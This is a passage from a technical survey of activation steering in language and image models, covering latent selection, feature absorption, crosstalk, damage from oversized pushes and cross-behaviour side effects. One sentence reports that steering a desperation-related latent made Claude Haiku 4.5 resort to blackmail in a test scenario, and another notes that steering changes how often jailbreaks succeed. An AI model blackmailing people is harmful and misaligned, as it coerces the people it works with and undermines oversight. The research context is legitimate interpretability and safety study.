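Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums as human labels. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and predicted a tag, such as "baseball", when that share exceeded a threshold. They compared these predictions with the real tags using an F1 score, which is high when a latent is active on most posts with the tag and on few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

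Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional weight matrices, and matched them for several forums. Prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, useful mainly for checking whether a label is right.

Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Latents chosen by detection alone still steered better than random ones, even under their original machine-written labels. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that a latent's activity is a poor guide to how well it steers, but the two studies measure different kinds of detection. In the Arad study, a latent that is active on the word "primary" has a high input score if it also promotes that word. The forum test favours latents that are active through much of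 a text on a topic, including at tokens where the next word about the topic is still to come. Such latents may be more likely to help produce that word.

Besides changing the selection, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas the benchmark used one strength for all. Their labels were also simpler, which improved prompting results too.

Latents that are easy to describe are not necessarily good for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each autoencoder on how well a language model could describe its latents and how well those latents steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest autoencoders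 and around zero or slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence, defined from the probabilities of its k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

They ranked latents by the size of the change in C, in either direction, and kept the best-steering tier for each autoencoder. This raised steering scores by 53% compared with selection by output score, and the link with interpretability disappeared. But the criterion doesn't account for which tokens become more or less likely. A latent that disrupts many unrelated predictions can rank as high as one that promotes a single concept, so selecting latents this way may improve steering without reducing side effects.

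### Two latents for green

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example in which one cannot identify the right latent from the usual descriptions. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but learns to reproduce a model's computation instead of its activations. Two of its latents were active on the word "green", promoted green-related tokens, and lay in similar middle layers. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

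The second latent concerned colour codes. Suppressing it changed the model's answer for the code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Steering this latent to control talk about green would probably have little effect on that talk and cause some odd changes in code. Those changes could be mistaken for crosstalk unless someone checked which later latents the direction feeds.

Goel and colleagues tested whether such connections help in choosing the right latent. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected a given prompt when suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and guessing would average 0.5.

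| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus its strongest connections to later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating texts alone were barely better than guessing. The test was small and its groups were deliberately hard, so the figures do not give the error rate of ordinary latent selection. But the problem also occurs in practical work. When researchers turned up several latents related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Its later connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other latents' connections suggested only discussing it.

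### Dictionaries that split and absorb features

Careful selection cannot help if the dictionary has no latent for the feature. Shi and colleagues review several ways the training objective causes this. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, whether or not those latents match the network's features.

Splitting replaces one feature with several narrower latents. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a better combined score for accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 small, they found a binary property of word position spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Steering one of these latents changes only part of the feature, so a researcher may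 increase the steering strength to compensate.

Absorption affects features in a hierarchy, where a specific feature occurs only when a general one does. A short example from the survey, based on work by Chanin and colleagues, shows how it arises. Take two perpendicular feature directions of length 1, w₁ and w₂, and suppose that feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. The activation is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Give the dictionary two latents with detecting directions u₁ and u₂ and decoder directions d₁ and d₂:

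u₁ = w₁ − δw₂, u₂ = w₂

d₁ = w₁, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

Here δ can be anything from 0 to 1. When both features are present, latent 1 has activation 1 − δ and latent 2 has activation 1. The decoder outputs (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂, so reconstruction is perfect for every δ. But total activation falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises, so a penalty on total activation is lowest at δ = 1. At that value, latent 1 is inactive whenever feature 2 is present, and latent 2 represents both features.

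| | No absorption (δ = 0) | Full absorption (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of latents 1 and 2 when both features are present | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Overlap between the two features | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Change in feature 1 from adding d₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Reading of feature 1 after switching off latent 2 when both features are present | 1 | 0 |

This network has two features in at least two dimensions and no superposition. Steering along latent 2 still raises feature 1 by one unit, and switching latent 2 off removes both features. The decoder directions also overlap by 0.71, so a researcher who compared decoder overlaps with side effects would find the relationship expected from crosstalk. This weakens the evidence from decoder overlap in the experiments on crowding and on pairs of latents, since absorption would produce some of the same correlation.

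Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that detected words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Switching off the "short" latent at that token lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction for "begins with S" from the "short" latent. A method that compares the meanings of descriptions would treat "the word short" and "words beginning with S" as unrelated, so it could misclassify a pair like this as accidental overlap.

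In a wider survey of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. All these tests on trained models concern first-letter spelling, and the rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

### Merged latents that imitate crosstalk

Dictionaries that are too narrow make the opposite error. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that often occur together. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂, and the dictionary gives them a single latent with decoder direction

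d = (w₁ + w₂)/√2

Adding αd raises the readings of both features by 0.71α. d overlaps with the readout of feature 2 only because d is a poor estimate of w₁, and steering along w₁ itself would leave feature 2 unchanged. But if the researcher has named the latent after feature 1, the change in feature 2 will look like crosstalk, because it follows the crosstalk equation exactly.

The radiology latent that introduced lung collapse along with fluid could be a merged latent of this kind. To check this, a researcher would need a second estimate of the target direction, perhaps from a wider dictionary or labelled examples. If the side effect disappears when steering with the new estimate at a strength that moves the target equally far, the merge caused it. If it persists, the features may really overlap, or the second estimate may contain the same mixture. Labelled examples are vulnerable to this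 because features that occur together in text also tend to occur together in the examples.

A merged latent can also correctly describe the network. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes merged two features when dimensions were scarce, and an accurate dictionary would have to merge them too. Shi and colleagues point out that good reconstruction does not show whether the dictionary or the network merged the features. If the network did, the side effect does come from the shortage of dimensions, in the extreme case where the two features' overlap is 1.

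Dictionaries can also use up latents on properties that the model ignores. Standard autoencoders detect a latent with an inner product, which grows with the length of the activation, although later layers normalise most of that length away. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) made the influence of length learnable. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the best single latent's accuracy at identifying a concept from 67% to 81%, with no change in reconstruction quality. Most of the improvement came from latents missing from the standard dictionary. The standard latents with no counterpart in the new dictionary were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. A researcher looking for a missing concept in the standard dictionary would have to use a less suitable latent.

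### A matching direction and a silent latent

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested dictionaries on a toy network whose features he knew. The network stored 22 of 32 features in 8 dimensions, so they were in superposition. He trained autoencoders with 128 latents and matched each feature to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, counting only matches of at least 0.90.

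In a good dictionary, which allowed 4 active latents at a time, all 22 features had a match. Two of the matched latents were silent, meaning they were never active when their feature was present, even though their cosines were above 0.999. In a deliberately poor dictionary, which allowed 13 active latents, 18 features had a match, and three of the matched latents were silent. Bal's abstract reports a much higher silent rate of 77%, from an earlier run. That rate covers the closest latent to each of the 22 features, 17 of which were silent, but he identifies only one of the 17 as reaching the 0.90 threshold.

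The two silent matches in the good dictionary had the same cause. The network had placed features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder covered both with one latent. Because activations cannot be negative, the latent was active for feature 1 and silent for feature 8, so switching it off did nothing to feature 8. Pushing it in the negative direction raised feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other features. A silent latent can therefore be excellent for steering if the researcher chooses the right sign. With the wrong sign, the push raises feature 1 and suppresses feature 8. This error occurs both because the dictionary has no separate latent for feature 8 and because superposition put the two features on almost the same line.

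Bal also matched 83 concepts to latents in a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, estimating each concept's direction from only eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5. For these, steering changed the target concept by a median of 2.2 times as much as it changed the other concepts on average. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Steering it to change one of these concepts could well affect the others, but the estimated directions may share something unrelated to the concepts, such as prompt style.

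### Building a vector from measured effects

In SAE-targeted steering, Chalnev and colleagues use the dictionary to measure what steering does, then build a vector to produce the wanted effect. They do not assume that a latent's decoder direction is the right one to add.

To measure the effects of a steering vector x, they add it to Gemma-2-2B while the model writes short texts. They then run the unsteered model on those texts and record the average activation of each of 16,384 latents. Subtracting the averages for ordinary texts gives a list of changes, y. This captures what ends up in the writing, including anything that later layers contribute. The researchers collected such lists for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder directions of a larger dictionary, and fitted a linear map:

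ŷ = xM + b

The predicted change in latent j is x·Mⱼ + bⱼ, where Mⱼ is column j of the matrix M. Mⱼ plays the same role as a readout direction in the crosstalk equation, except that it describes the effect on finished text instead of the reading at one layer. The term b describes changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector. For example, the largest change by far from steering with the month latent was in a latent that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

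The vector for target latent j is

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

which they then scale to length 1. The first term is the direction that raises latent j most per unit of push. The second is the direction whose predicted effects most resemble b, so subtracting it reduces the changes common to all steering.

The formula does not remove side effects on particular latents. Steering along Mⱼ should still move latent i by an amount proportional to Mᵢ·Mⱼ. No formula could remove all such effects in general, because the vector has only 2,304 components and there are 16,384 latents to control.

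Chalnev and colleagues compared steering methods on nine topics. They scored each method at its best strength by multiplying a judge's score for the topic by its score for coherence. Targeted vectors averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for differences between mean activations and 0.13 for decoder directions. The gap was largest for London, where the decoder direction scored 0.006 and the targeted vector 0.54. At strengths well above its best, this vector made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The scores show that targeted vectors give much better control than decoder directions, but they do not include a count of unrelated topics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fewer side effects.

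Later methods target several latents together. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) sets a desired change for a range of latents, with different weights, so that it can cover a concept that the dictionary has split. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) considers what each new latent would add to the set already selected.

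### Does better selection rule out crosstalk?

Crosstalk may have caused a side effect even if choosing a better latent removes it, because the better latent may overlap less with other features. Duan used geometry and other statistics to choose latents with fewer side effects. A method that does not use geometry could still favour isolated latents by accident, and its success would then be evidence for crosstalk.

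Choosing latents for their effect on the output may instead favour those with close neighbours, since Khan and colleagues found that such latents needed less steering strength to raise refusals. Determining which bias applies would require comparing overlap in the selected and rejected latents, and Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Selection by output score also favours later layers, where fewer computations remain to spread the effect of steering.

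If a side effect shrinks when a researcher replaces a decoder direction with a targeted vector, the decoder direction may have been a poor estimate of the feature. Or the new vector may avoid the readouts of other features that do overlap with the target. The linear map cannot distinguish these cases, and it also includes links that the model learned for good reason, such as the one from a date to a year.

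A fairer test would vary selection and overlap separately. Researchers could compare latents that have equal overlap but high or low output scores, then latents that have equal output scores but more or less overlap. In both comparisons, the steering strength should be set so that each latent moves the target by the same amount. Computing an output score takes only one run of the model per latent, and computing decoder overlaps takes none, so researchers could start with existing dictionaries.

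Bal's toy network comes closest to such a control because he trained both dictionaries on the same network, so the overlaps between its features were identical. Steering with the good dictionary changed the target by a median of 37.7 times the average change in another feature, compared with 16.9 times for the poor one. The good dictionary's side effects were therefore about 55% smaller per unit of intended change, which suggests that the poor dictionary's lower quality caused a little over half of its side effects. The rest remained with the good dictionary, as one would expect in a network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. This split comes from one training run of each dictionary and slightly different sets of matched features, so it could be quite different in a language model.

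## Side effects that come from pushing too hard

Steering too hard can damage a model's output even when the direction is well chosen. The model's later layers learned to process the activations that occurred in training, and a strong enough push produces an activation unlike any of them. The output may then be incoherent whatever the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one hypothesis for why steering fails and links it to low-quality text. Entanglement with other features would instead change unrelated features.

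### Leaving the normal range of activations

According to a theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), adding a random vector to an activation almost surely produces one that doesn't occur naturally. This is true even of tiny vectors, which mostly have little effect on a language model's output. Any damage must therefore depend on how far the activation has moved, not only on whether it occurs naturally.

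Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. For a push of strength m, they model how well the later layers can still use the activation as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation lies closest to the normal region, L sets how far the push can go before quality falls, and p sets how steeply it falls. Positive and negative pushes have separate values of all three.

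They tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the target concept and one its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers instead of any other text. Preference rose linearly for small pushes and then levelled off, while utility peaked near m = 0 and fell on both sides. The formula fitted the utility curves with R² typically above 0.97.

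The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because each utility curve is a smooth hump and the formula has up to eight adjustable parameters. Xu and colleagues also inferred the distance from the normal region instead of measuring it. Crosstalk would also lower utility, because utility falls whenever probability moves to other text, including a coherent answer that brings in an unrelated topic.

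One kind of general damage follows from how transformers work. Most layers rescale the activation to a standard length before reading it. If the activation has length H and the push has length s and is perpendicular to it, the new length is √(H² + s²), so rescaling multiplies every existing reading by

1/√(1 + (s/H)²)

A steering vector half as long as the activation weakens all existing feature readings by 11%. A vector of equal length weakens them by 29%, and one twice as long weakens them by 55%. The weakening affects even features that don't overlap with the steering direction.

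### Telling general damage from crosstalk

Crosstalk should depend on how much a feature overlaps with the direction being pushed, and it should reverse when the push reverses. General damage from pushing too hard should depend on the size of the push relative to the activation, and be similar for most directions and both signs. It should show up as repetition, broken formatting and lower scores on many unrelated tests.

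At high strength, the two kinds of side effect become hard to tell apart, because many small overlaps push features over their thresholds at once. In the earlier example of 16,384 random directions, a push of five units lifted about 2,800 absent features over the threshold, and ten units would lift about 5,200. As the strength grows, the number approaches half of all features for any direction, since about half of the overlaps are positive. In Claude 3 Sonnet, ordinary text activated fewer than 300 latents per token, so activating thousands of unrelated features at once would give the later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

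Crosstalk is then one way of leaving the normal range, so the two causes cannot be separated by counting the changed features. They can still be separated by looking at which features changed, because a push along −d would activate the other half.

### Strength sweeps in language models

*AxBench* compares steering strengths for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its eight steering methods include decoder directions, differences between mean activations, and ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept. The researchers tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported scores on the other half.

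With every method, the answers followed the instruction less well as the steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so pushing too hard eventually weakened even the intended effect. In the later layers, the score mostly kept rising. The decline in instruction following is what we would expect from general damage, since it occurred with every method, regardless of how the researchers found the direction.

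Some directions still have smaller side effects than others. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given level of instruction following, perhaps because a better direction needs a smaller push for the same effect. A poorly chosen feature can therefore lead to pushing too hard. At the selected strengths, the average overall score out of 2 was 0.54 for ReFT-r1, 0.24 for differences between means and 0.17 for autoencoder latents, compared with 0.89 for prompting. The rerun by Jørgensen and Hansen suggests that better-chosen latents would have scored much higher.

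The sweep cannot show how much of the decline is damage, because some of it may be the intended effect taken too far. For example, an answer entirely about the Golden Gate Bridge fails to follow an instruction about cooking. The scores also don't measure unrelated concepts, so they would not directly show whether the model had started to mention cathedrals too.

Questions with known answers make damage easier to see. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish, and tested one of them, Qwen 3.5-2B, on 200 school-level science questions. Its accuracy was 92% without steering and 80.5% with moderate steering towards Chinese. Of the 174 moderately steered answers in a valid format, 92.5% were correct, so formatting errors caused much of the loss. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese, which would have scored highest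 on a check of output language alone, but none gave a valid final answer and accuracy was zero.

Srivastav also tested steering at layers throughout several models, in 20 combinations of model and steering direction. In all of them, strong enough steering in the later layers caused failures such as repetition, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the model. This fits the finding by Finlayson and colleagues that artificial activations become more natural as they pass through more layers, since steering late leaves few layers to correct the activations.

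### Image generators pushed out of range

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how far steering moves activations from their normal range. They examined four systems that erase objects, such as horses, from an image generator's output. All four use an autoencoder to find latents for the object. Two multiply those latents by a negative number, and the other two subtract a multiple of the decoder direction. Both edits can go well beyond switching a latent off.

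An image generator has a separate activation for each patch of the image. Cassano and colleagues compared the lengths of steered and normal activations at the median strength for each system, and used a vision-language model to look for visual artifacts. They also tested an alternative that uses the latents only as detectors. It replaces the activation of each patch where the latents detect the object with one from a patch of the same image where they don't.

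| System | Steered activations outside the normal range of lengths | Images with artifacts when steered | Images with artifacts when latents only detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| Autoencoder for SDXL Turbo | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Without any edit, only 1–2% of images had artifacts. Normal activations had lengths of around 100, while some steered ones reached about 1,000. The detector method removed objects nearly as well as steering in SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and better in G-SAE, where it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 78% for steering. The SDXL Turbo system removed only about 14% of objects with either method.

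The difference was even larger in human ratings than in the automated judge's. On a set of 150 images, a majority of 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7% of the images steered with SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those made with the detector method. The judge's figures were 39.5% and 14.0%.

These results show that pushing on the latents caused most of the artifacts, but they don't show that abnormal length was the reason. The detector method never uses the decoder direction, so it avoids both abnormal lengths and crosstalk along that direction. SAeUron and SAEmnesia also replace the original activation with the autoencoder's approximation, which adds its own error. Across the four systems, abnormal length predicted damage poorly. Nearly all of G-SAE's steered activations had abnormal lengths, yet G-SAE produced the fewest artifacts.

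### Steering without changing the length

A more direct test would keep the activation's length fixed while steering. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with a method called COAST, which also tries to avoid disturbing other features. They first scale the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. The aim is to find a new activation x, also of length 1, with a chosen overlap t with d. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along the other feature directions f:

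C(x) = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

Each f·(x − h) is the change the crosstalk equation gives for a feature with readout f. Since nobody has a full list of the features, the researchers replace Σ with the second moments of activations from ordinary text, E[hhᵀ]. The penalty for moving a distance s along a unit direction u is then s² times the average of (h·u)². For a step of 0.1, the penalty is 0.0005 if that average is 0.05, and a hundredth as much if the average is 0.0005. The penalty is therefore largest along directions in which ordinary activations have large components.

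COAST minimises C(x) subject to two conditions, that x has length 1 and that d·x = t. The points that meet both form a line of latitude around d, like the points on a globe at a fixed distance from the pole. The search starts where a direct rotation of h towards d would reach that latitude:

x₀ = td + √(1 − t²) u

In this formula, u is the part of h perpendicular to d, scaled to length 1. The method then takes small steps along the latitude, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. If the cost is the same in every direction, x₀ is already the best point and COAST is the same as plain rotation.

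Nguyen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six short benchmarks of general ability. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than adding a vector. But averaged over steering strengths, plain rotation's accuracy was within 0.33 points of COAST's, higher in two models and lower in the other two, and its steering success was within about two points. Most of the advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, as one would expect if general damage caused most of the loss of accuracy.

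This does not show that crosstalk was negligible, because second moments may be a poor estimate of what the later layers read. COAST also favours movement along directions that ordinary activations rarely use, where even a small step gives the later layers an unusual input. It could therefore reduce crosstalk while taking the activation further from the normal range.

In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on all six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for their measure. However, the data points came from two steering methods at different strengths, and a larger push both increases collateral damage and lowers accuracy. The length of the push alone might have correlated with accuracy just as well.

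### What a random direction controls for

If an effect depends on the direction of a steering vector, a random vector of the same length should not produce it. In one of Srivastav's tests on Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 0.027. The vector's size alone therefore does not explain the switch to Chinese.

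The control is harder to interpret for side effects, because random directions also cause crosstalk. In the earlier example, random directions overlapped with other features slightly more in total than evenly spread directions did. A random push therefore disturbs other features about as much in total as a push along a real feature. Subtracting the effect of the random push removes this diffuse crosstalk along with the general damage. The remaining side effects come from unusually large overlaps, links the model has learned, or a badly chosen direction. A large effect from random directions is therefore not evidence against superposition.

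Random directions also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to meaning. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, but ordinary random directions are chosen without regard to this variation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that this could explain part of the difference in sensitivity and proposes random directions that match the natural variation. It also identifies a flaw in an earlier control, which moved one activation towards another. This subtracts part of the original activation, and it changed the output more than moving the activation without the subtraction.

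One of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's controls is the difference between two randomly paired activations, which matches a steering vector made from contrasting prompts in everything except meaning. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), GPT-2 was more sensitive to having its activations moved towards ones assembled from SAE latents than towards points drawn at random from the distribution of activations. This is another reason a control matched only for length can understate general damage.

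A model's behaviour can also be more sensitive to one push than to another of almost the same size and direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector along each direction. Removing the vector's components along the most sensitive directions barely changes its length or direction.

### Why studies disagree about random directions

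In some experiments, random directions do almost nothing. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a random direction produced the target behaviour at a rate of at most 0.01, while several real steering vectors reached 0.92 to 0.95 at the same strengths. Random directions also barely changed the judged behaviours in Ong and colleagues' tests.

Some of the larger Qwen models in Srivastav's experiments drifted substantially towards English after random pushes. In every model tested on English and another language, steering towards English also worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. These models may default to English when disturbed. A side effect that looks specific, such as a change of language, can therefore come from general disturbance.

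Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models towards 11 tasks by adding a direction after every layer. At a fixed strength, random directions rarely worked. In Llama-3.1-8B they averaged 24.7%, compared with 73.8% for directions from trained probes. But when the researchers used ten examples per task to learn how the strength should vary with the activation, random directions reached 63.1%. The later layers can evidently use information carried by the varying strength even when the direction has no meaning, so a random direction is a control only if its strength does not depend on the text.

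They also measured "brain damage", their term for the loss on other tasks after steering towards one. Steering along probe directions did less damage than steering along random ones when the target was step-by-step mathematical reasoning, but for two other targets the result varied between models. They fitted the steering strength separately for each direction, so the random steering may have been stronger. General instruction following hardly suffered, but performance on narrower tasks could fall much more.

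These results mostly do not conflict, because they concern different outcomes. A disturbed model can easily lose accuracy or change its wording, but it is unlikely to produce one particular behaviour by chance unless that behaviour is its default. A random control is therefore informative only for the outcome and strength tested. If a random vector of equal length leaves a benchmark score unchanged, a loss caused by the chosen direction needs a more specific explanation. Researchers can then steer with an unrelated latent, matched for its effect on the output, to test whether the loss depends on the target feature or would follow from any direction the model is sensitive to.

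## Side effects between whole behaviours

People usually steer towards a whole behaviour, such as conciseness or empathy. A steering vector for a behaviour can contain components of many features, so its side effects are harder to trace than those of a single latent. Ong and colleagues measured these side effects across dozens of behaviours. Their results are evidence against overlap between steering vectors as the main cause. The side effects could still come from overlap with the readouts of later layers, from links that the model learned in training, or both.

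### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

The 67 behaviours range from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They then steered with each of these vectors on 96 prompts, in six sets chosen so that different behaviours could appear. For example, a model can show caution about dangerous requests only if some of the prompts contain them.

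For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent and varied, which makes pushing too hard an unlikely cause of most of the side effects. Within that range, they fitted a straight line to the judge's scores s at different strengths α, separately for each prompt:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

The average slope over the prompts is one entry, Mᵢⱼ, of a cross-effect matrix whose rows are the steered behaviours and whose columns are the measured ones. Multiplying Mᵢⱼ by the width of the range of steering strengths gives the total change in score. For example, if the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the slope is 5, the score changes by 0.2 points on the scale from 1 to 4.

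Each matrix took about 128,000 steered answers. When the researchers rebuilt the matrices from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A straight line was a reasonable summary, although 12% to 23% of the prompt-level tests detected curvature, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A judge from another model family gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people is less certain, because when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the agreement met the researchers' standard for only four.

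| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation explained by plain cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variation explained by the best version of cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

Some effects were much larger than the median. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

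Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The median significant side effect was about 30 times larger. Random pushes also cause diffuse crosstalk, so a side effect of that size probably has a cause specific to the vector, such as a few large overlaps, a learned link, or a vector that mixes several behaviours. However, this control covered just six entries of the matrix, and it gives only a rough limit on diffuse crosstalk because models dampen random pushes more than pushes along real concepts.

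### Similar vectors with different side effects

If overlap between steering vectors caused the side effects, similar vectors should have strong effects on each other's behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested this by leaving out one behaviour at a time, fitting a line from cosine similarity to the remaining matrix entries, and predicting the missing row and column. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so a researcher could not have chosen it without having the matrix.

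A common safety check is to compare a steering vector with the model's refusal direction. In these experiments, vectors with a higher cosine similarity to that direction did not tend to increase refusals more. The correlations were slightly negative in all three models, but not distinguishable from zero. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing the refusal component from steering vectors undid part of their effect on how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded. The two results are compatible because a component can contribute to an effect without reliably predicting its total size.

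Cosine is also the same in both directions, so no adjustment to it can account for two behaviours whose effects on each other have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B). Most of these held up under a stricter test that required both effects to be reliable.

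Any symmetric similarity measure predicts the same sign for both effects, so for these pairs one of its two predictions is always wrong. The crosstalk equation can predict opposite signs because each effect depends on a different combination of steering vector and readout.

### Predicting side effects from later readouts

Ong and colleagues used this difference to forecast side effects before any steering. They represented the steered behaviour by its vector vᵢ and the affected behaviour by a probe rⱼ, a direction trained to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers later. A matrix W, the propagation map, connects the two layers. They trained it to predict the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is

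predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The map converts the push into its effect at the later layer, and the probe measures how much of that effect will register as behaviour j. Both came from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how this can produce opposite signs. Suppose the vector for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine of 0.6. The map doubles the second coordinate, and the probes are (1, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 0.5) for disclosure.

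| Steered behaviour | Push after the map | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 1.6) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Each vector raises its own behaviour. Steering thoroughness also raises disclosure, but steering disclosure lowers thoroughness, although with a cosine of 0.6 we would expect both side effects to be positive. Without the map, the forecast for the effect of steering disclosure on thoroughness would be +0.2 instead of −0.2.

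The forecaster's rankings of the affected behaviours had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured rankings for vectors whose side effects were held out, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Without the map, the forecaster's correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.34. All of these correlations are far below the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow.

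The forecaster got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50% to 58% of them. Plain cosine was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. Cosine can do this well because most pairs do not have opposite signs. The forecaster has a clearer advantage in ranking the side effects, and it can also cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

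Most of the remaining error came from the probes. The researchers steered the models, recorded how the later activations moved, and fitted a new readout for each behaviour to the measured side effects. These readouts reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 for vectors left out of the fitting. The original probes, applied to the same recorded movements, reached only 0.33 in Gemma-3-4B. Side effects on behaviour therefore depend fairly linearly on how steering moves the later activations, but probes trained on ordinary text estimate the relevant directions poorly.

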